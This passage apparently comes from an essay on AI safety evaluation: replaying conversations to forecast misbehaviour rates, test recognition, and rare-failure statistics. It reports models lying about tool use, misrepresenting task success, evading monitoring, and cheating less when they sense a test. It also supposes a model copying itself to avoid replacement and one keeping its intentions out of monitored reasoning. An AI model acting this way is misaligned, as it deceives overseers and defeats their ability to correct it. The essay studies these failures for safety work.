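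The optimists' argument is strong for methods such as testing whether people can read a model's internal workings, because the result doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, at least while the model can't disguise those workings. The argument is weak for methods such as counting how often a model behaves well, which may measure only how well the model understands its situation. A patient model, like the evil twin in Christiano's toy problem, could have a perfect record, and a longer record would be no more reassuring.

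People who expect a sudden break should worry less if researchers repeatedly use weak models to predict how a safeguard will perform on a stronger one, and are right on the first attempt. The best evidence would include models that had just become able to defeat a simulated overseer. People who expect continuity should worry more if safeguards pass every test at smaller scales and then fail abruptly at the next, especially if the failures begin when the models can first benefit from them. The disappointing result with Sonnet 4 doesn't fit that pattern, because the method stopped working for an apparently mundane reason and an ordinary evaluation revealed the failure immediately.

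### Testing the training procedure or the trained model

Suppose developers build a simulated world, or sandbox, to test whether an AI is safe. They could test a training procedure by running it many times in many sandboxes and checking that it always produces a well-behaved AI, then run it again from scratch in the real world. Or they could train one AI in the sandbox, check it thoroughly, and release that same AI.

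The advantage of releasing the same AI that was tested is that the AI itself doesn't change. But its goals may not mean the same thing outside the test. An AI that helps the inhabitants of a simulation might continue to care about them rather than real people, or about something that only resembled human welfare in the sandbox. It might also have worked out that it was being tested.

If the developers test the procedure instead, the real AI will be a new one, and the inference is statistical. Even if thirty runs all succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit also assumes that training in the real world is like another run in the sandbox, an assumption the lottery study tests in a small way. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference to how easily tools could find the cake quirk. Changing the source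 of the data made a substantial difference with the submarine quirk, even though the method and the rate of the behaviour stayed the same. The data therefore has to count as part of the procedure, and it is one of the things most likely to change between the sandbox and the real world.

Both kinds of test are more convincing when the developers have a theory of why the AI should behave well and use the sandbox to check it. A programmer who understands why a sorting program works on short lists can trust it on long ones, but has much less reason to if they only adjusted it until ten short lists came out right. Developers who keep changing a training procedure until the AI passes their tests are in this second position, and they may have found an AI that is good at passing the tests rather than one that behaves well in general.

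### Small experiments and large ones together

Cotra prefers experiments on large models to toy demonstrations whenever researchers can afford them, because she thinks people should practise something as close as possible to what they will eventually have to do. Large models may have quirks that a solution has to deal with or could exploit. Working with them also builds practical knowledge, such as how to manage human evaluators, that toy demonstrations don't teach.

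The usual objection to large experiments is that too many things happen at once. If a new oversight method improves a large model, the cause might be the idea behind the method, better training data, or extra attention from the engineers. A small experiment lets researchers isolate the effect and switch it off again. Much machine-learning research combines both kinds of experiment. Researchers start with an intuition, demonstrate it in a simple model where little else could explain the result, and then look for the same effect in realistic data.

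Researchers could also work in the opposite direction, using a failure on a large model to design tests on small ones. Wen and colleagues found a promising method on small models, tried it on Sonnet 4, and traced its failure there to weak preferences. They could now choose small models or questions for which the preferences are equally weak, and test with little compute whether letting the model reason before it answers makes them strong enough for the method to work. If it does, they would have a specific prediction to test on the large model. If it doesn't, they would know that the method needs a clearer signal than some models provide, and they could check for that signal before trying the method elsewhere.

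## Checking forecasts against deployed systems

The most direct way to test whether a result transfers is to use it to forecast something about the target, record the forecast, and then measure the target. Researchers also need to settle in advance what they will measure, how and when they will measure it, and which simpler forecast theirs has to beat. If they choose the measurement or the comparison after seeing the outcome, they can make almost any forecast look good.

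Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI checked forecasts against successive versions of the model behind ChatGPT, and reported the results in June 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their artificial setting replays real conversations, so it is far more realistic than a thought experiment about simulated people. Some forecasts were still badly wrong, and the researchers worked out roughly why.

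### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose a developer is about to replace a chatbot with a newer version and wants to know how often the new one will misbehave. Deployment simulation, as the researchers call their method, has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old version, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new version write the next reply.
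3. Have another model check every reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
4. After the release, run the same check on the new version's real conversations.

In the main test, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of the model, and used the roughly 700,000 from GPT-5.4 to check the forecasts.

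The researchers registered their first forecasts before the release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They scored the new forecasts, which were therefore blind but not strictly made in advance.

The team also had to correct some mistakes after seeing the outcomes. For example, they had recorded the old version's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 127.2, and the real rate was 322.3. With the wrong figure for the old version, the forecast looked more accurate than assuming no change, but with the right figure it was much less accurate. The team published its results from before and after the corrections, so readers can see how much the results changed.

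### How good the forecasts were

The forecasts ranged from excellent to useless, as these examples show (all rates are per 100,000 replies):

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
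| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) correctly indicated that GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking about three times as often as GPT-5.2, which a developer would want to know before release. Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The team forecast a steep fall in the rate, and its forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Errors this large were unusual, and OpenAI puts the median error across its forecasts at a factor of 1.5.

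Williams and colleagues also tested whether the replay predicted if each rate would rise or fall. They compared it with the "challenging prompts" that OpenAI already used in its safety tests, which are real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts cover only harmful content. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay gave the right direction 12 times and the prompts 7 times. Nine of these cases come from earlier releases that the team analysed in retrospect, but the replay was also right in all four GPT-5.4 cases. Three of the prompts' six failures concerned extremism, where no version gave an unsafe answer to any of the prompts, so they could not reveal a change. For the 14 smaller changes, the replay was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times, which is little better than guessing.

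Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares rates by their ratios. The correlation is high mostly because common misbehaviours stay common and rare ones stay rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for assuming that nothing would change.

The assumption of no change was also the simpler forecast that the team had undertaken to beat. To compare the two, it used a score based on how surprising the outcome was under each forecast. If K out of N replies show a misbehaviour and the forecast rate was p, the penalty per reply is

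−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

A lower penalty is better, and forecasting the true rate gives the lowest penalty on average. The replay did better than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. Its better forecast for lying about tools almost exactly offset its worse forecast for fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference in average penalty.

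Williams and colleagues point out that the replay had a smaller error than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Those are the changes that matter most to a developer. However, this comparison favours the replay, because an assumption of no change is bound to be wrong about categories chosen for having changed. A developer deciding whether to release a model can see only which large changes the replay forecasts, without knowing which will occur. The replay forecast a change of at least 1.5 times from GPT-5.2's measured rates in 8 categories, and the rate moved in the forecast direction in only 5 of them.

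Comparing one replay with another removes any error that affects both equally. A replay of GPT-5.2 gave a harassment rate of 37.6, and the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, so the replays indicated almost no change. The measured rate rose only from 56.0 to 63.4. Comparing the forecast with GPT-5.2's measured rate would have suggested a large fall. The team compared replays when it judged direction.

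### Where the error came from

A forecast like this can fail because the replay doesn't work quite like the real product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate these causes, the team took another measurement after the release, in which GPT-5.4 wrote new replies to its own recent conversations. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / replay of old conversations).

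The ratio of the real rate to the rate in the replay of new conversations measures how much the replay's environment distorts the rate, because the model and conversations are the same in both. The ratio of the two replay rates measures how much the change in conversations matters, because both replays use the same model and environment.

Suppose the real rate is 30, the replay of new conversations gives 10, and the replay of old conversations, which is the forecast, gives 5. The forecast is too low by a factor of 6, with a factor of 3 coming from the environment and a factor of 2 from using old conversations. If the replay of old conversations had given 30, the forecast would have matched the real rate, but only because two threefold errors cancelled. Making the environment more faithful would then have made the forecast worse.

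The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly faithful environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator-hacking forecast. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT, and they have since fixed it. They also think more recent conversations would help, because a single model's rates often varied more from week to week than rates typically varied from one model to the next. But OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks, which makes this comparison less certain.

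Researchers can diagnose many other gaps by creating an intermediate setting that shares some features with the toy problem and others with the target. For example, when the weak-to-strong method that worked on small models failed on Claude Sonnet 4, both the model and the data had changed. Running the method on the small models with the new data, and on Sonnet 4 with the old data, would help show which change caused the failure.

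A faithful environment is hardest to build for AI agents that use tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls whose outputs depend on files and websites that have since changed. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems would make the test realistic, but it could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools in a replay of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. A judging model was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to the network. This raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more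 capable judge might still notice differences that this one missed.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to publication. It is a crude stand-in for current use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

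Forecasts from public WildChat conversations were less accurate than those from recent private conversations, but better than one might expect. Across three GPT-5 releases, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with private data. GPT-5.1 also engaged in calculator hacking at about the same rate on the public conversations as in deployment, even though those conversations took place before any model was known to do this. An outside auditor could therefore have discovered the problem without private data.

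The method did much worse on six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished work, with errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Old chats contain few situations where a model could misbehave in these ways, and better checking of the replies can't make up for that.

Outside researchers have begun to measure how often deployed coding agents misbehave. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in about 2%. A forecast of these figures would have to use the same definitions and count by session, since one long session gives an agent many chances to misbehave.

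### Asking a model what it would do

Many safety tests are much further from deployment than a replay. They describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such tests lack construct validity as measures of how agents will behave.

In one of their examples, a questionnaire tells a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training. It adds that the model could secretly copy itself to avoid this, and asks whether it will. An agent working at the company would instead come across an email about a software update among lunch plans, the fire safety policy and gossip about rival products. Nobody would tell it that the email concerned its future, or that it had a decision to make.

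Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify four differences between answering a questionnaire and acting as an agent:

| | Questionnaire | Deployed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A short description that highlights the moral issue | A large stream of mostly irrelevant information |
| Output | Usually a choice between given answers | Actions that the agent puts together from simple steps |
| Interaction | One reply | Many steps, each with feedback |
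| Processing | No memory of earlier sessions | Memory, planning and stored notes |

In some experiments, models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried them out when working as agents. In another experiment, standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Models also often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. If a model gives different answers about the same situation, those answers can't all be accurate predictions of what it would do.

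The two authors call their evidence preliminary and the question open. The experiments show that a model's actions can differ from its answers, but a questionnaire might still predict which of two models will behave worse. Researchers could test this by giving the same questionnaire to several models and comparing the scores with each model's measured rate of bad behavior in deployment. The results for OpenAI's challenging prompts are a reason for doubt, because those prompts were real conversations and still gave the wrong direction, or none, for almost half of the large changes.

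### When the model recognises the test

A test can also mislead because the model realises it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways for GPT-5.2. They showed each transcript to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how it was being overseen.

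| Source of the transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| A mathematics competition | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly every conventional test when asked, often from obvious clues such as an exam-style question, but it was much less likely to mention being tested while working. Results also varied widely around the average for the scheming tests. The model never mentioned being tested for alignment in eight of the fifteen sets, but did so 44% of the time in the largest set. The replayed conversations were much more like real use on all three measures.

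A model that recognises a test might behave worse rather than better because it thinks nothing real is at stake, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them its purpose changed their success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was true and in the other if it was false.

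*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that the open model Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its abilities than when it treated it as a test of safety. Developers who try to suppress all of a model's awareness of tests could therefore change the results in ways they didn't intend.

In November 2026 this became a practical dispute about Anthropic's newest models. The company had reported high scores for awareness of testing in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the report left it unclear how common such awareness was and gave little or no indication of whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without this information,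 readers don't know how to adjust the results.

A small experiment on a related model suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it often cheated. When one added sentence told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour", the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used a single task, and peralice called it very tentative. The added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that merely mentioning a test has little effect.

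The post's original title called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid", but the author later became less sure of this and changed it. The difference between paranoia and awareness matters for transfer. A paranoid model suspects a test everywhere, so its suspicion also affects its behaviour in real use, and its test results may still be a good guide to that behaviour. A model that can tell tests from real use could behave well only in the tests. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from a figure such as 43% unless they also know how often the model suspects a test in deployment.

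*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind. The model mentioned being tested about as often in tests as in real use, except in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. This is some evidence that the other tests were realistic. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as the report acknowledges, so researchers also need to compare what the model does in the two settings.

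### Scoring a toy that ranks methods

Often researchers only need a toy to tell them which method is best. They can check this by ranking several methods in the toy, ranking them again in the target, and comparing the two lists. Suppose five oversight methods come out like this:

| Method | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in the toy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank in the target | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

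Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement. If d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods, it is

1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8.

A value of 1 means the lists are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Even with a correlation of 0.8, a developer who relied on the toy would choose A when B is better. A correlation of 0.8 is also weak evidence when there are only five methods. Of their 120 possible orders, 8 give a correlation of at least 0.8, so a toy that ranked methods at random would do this well about 7% of the time.

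The rank correlation also doesn't measure how much worse the wrong choice is. If method A catches 80% of errors in the target and method B catches 81%, choosing A by mistake hardly matters. If A catches 50% and B catches 80%, it matters a lot, but the rank correlation is the same. A developer who wants to choose a single method should therefore also report how much worse the method chosen on the toy problem performs in the target than the best available one.

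Roboticists use a similar measure to judge their simulators. In 2020 Abhishek Kadian and colleagues ran several navigation programs both in a simulator and on a real robot, and found a correlation of only 0.18 between the two sets of success rates. Some programs had learned to slide along the simulator's walls, a shortcut that fails in a real building. Adjusting the simulator raised the correlation to 0.84. The winning method on a toy control problem might likewise exploit something that exists only in the toy.

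Sheahan and Carroll applied rank correlation to models instead of methods. They ranked five OpenAI models by how often each misbehaved in the WildChat replay, then ranked them again by how often each misbehaved in production. Across 18 kinds of misbehaviour, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. That is high enough to be useful for deciding which model to examine first, but too low to be the basis for deciding which one to release.

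Sheahan and Carroll found a much higher correlation, 0.973, between two artificial tests. One was an overall WildChat ranking of 11 models from several companies, and the other was a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that puts models in invented high-stakes situations. Neither ranking comes from deployment, so their agreement can't show that either is accurate about deployment. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or following instructions badly. In that case, a model's good rank on Petri would be weaker evidence about the serious dangers Petri is designed to reveal.

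### Failures too rare to appear

A forecast of zero failures needs particular care, because even a perfect record in 100,000 independent trials allows a failure rate of up to about 3 per 100,000 at 95% confidence. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.00003. At that rate, a system that wrote 100 million replies a day would fail about 3,000 times a day.

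The real limit is often higher. If the checker notices only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6 per 100,000. The trials may also be less independent than they look. The 100,000 trials might be 100 attempts at each of 1,000 situations. If the model always does the same thing in the same situation, they provide no more evidence than 1,000 trials would, and the limit rises to about 3 per 1,000.

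Ruling out a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of is harder still. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds and found none. They assumed that their search would find any kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten unknown kinds, so they could only rule out kinds that occur more often than about 3 times per 100,000 replies. For a known failure, a seventh of the data would give the same limit. Their evidence that the search works is also thin. It would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release, but that was the only new kind of misbehaviour they knew of, and it was fairly common.

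More data helps slowly, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Researchers can do better by sampling more heavily where they expect trouble and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Suppose that 1% of conversations are of a risky kind and that all the failures occur there. Finding no failures in 100,000 risky conversations then limits the overall rate to about 3 per 10 million. This only works if the researchers are right about where the failures occur.

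A forecast can also match the measured rate because both miss the same failures. OpenAI used the same checking model before and after release, and for many kinds of dishonesty that model relied on the tested model's written reasoning. If the tested model learned to keep its intentions out of that reasoning, the forecast and the measured rate could match exactly even though both were far too low.

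Even a good measurement of today's deployment doesn't measure how future systems will behave. The GPT-5 models were similar to one another, and people used them in similar ways over about eight months. A more capable model will attract different requests and may receive much more access to other systems. Old conversations can't show whether a model would decline opportunities it didn't have at the time. Developers can look for early signs of trouble by making forecasts for every release and recording whether forecast errors grow each time they give the model new tools.
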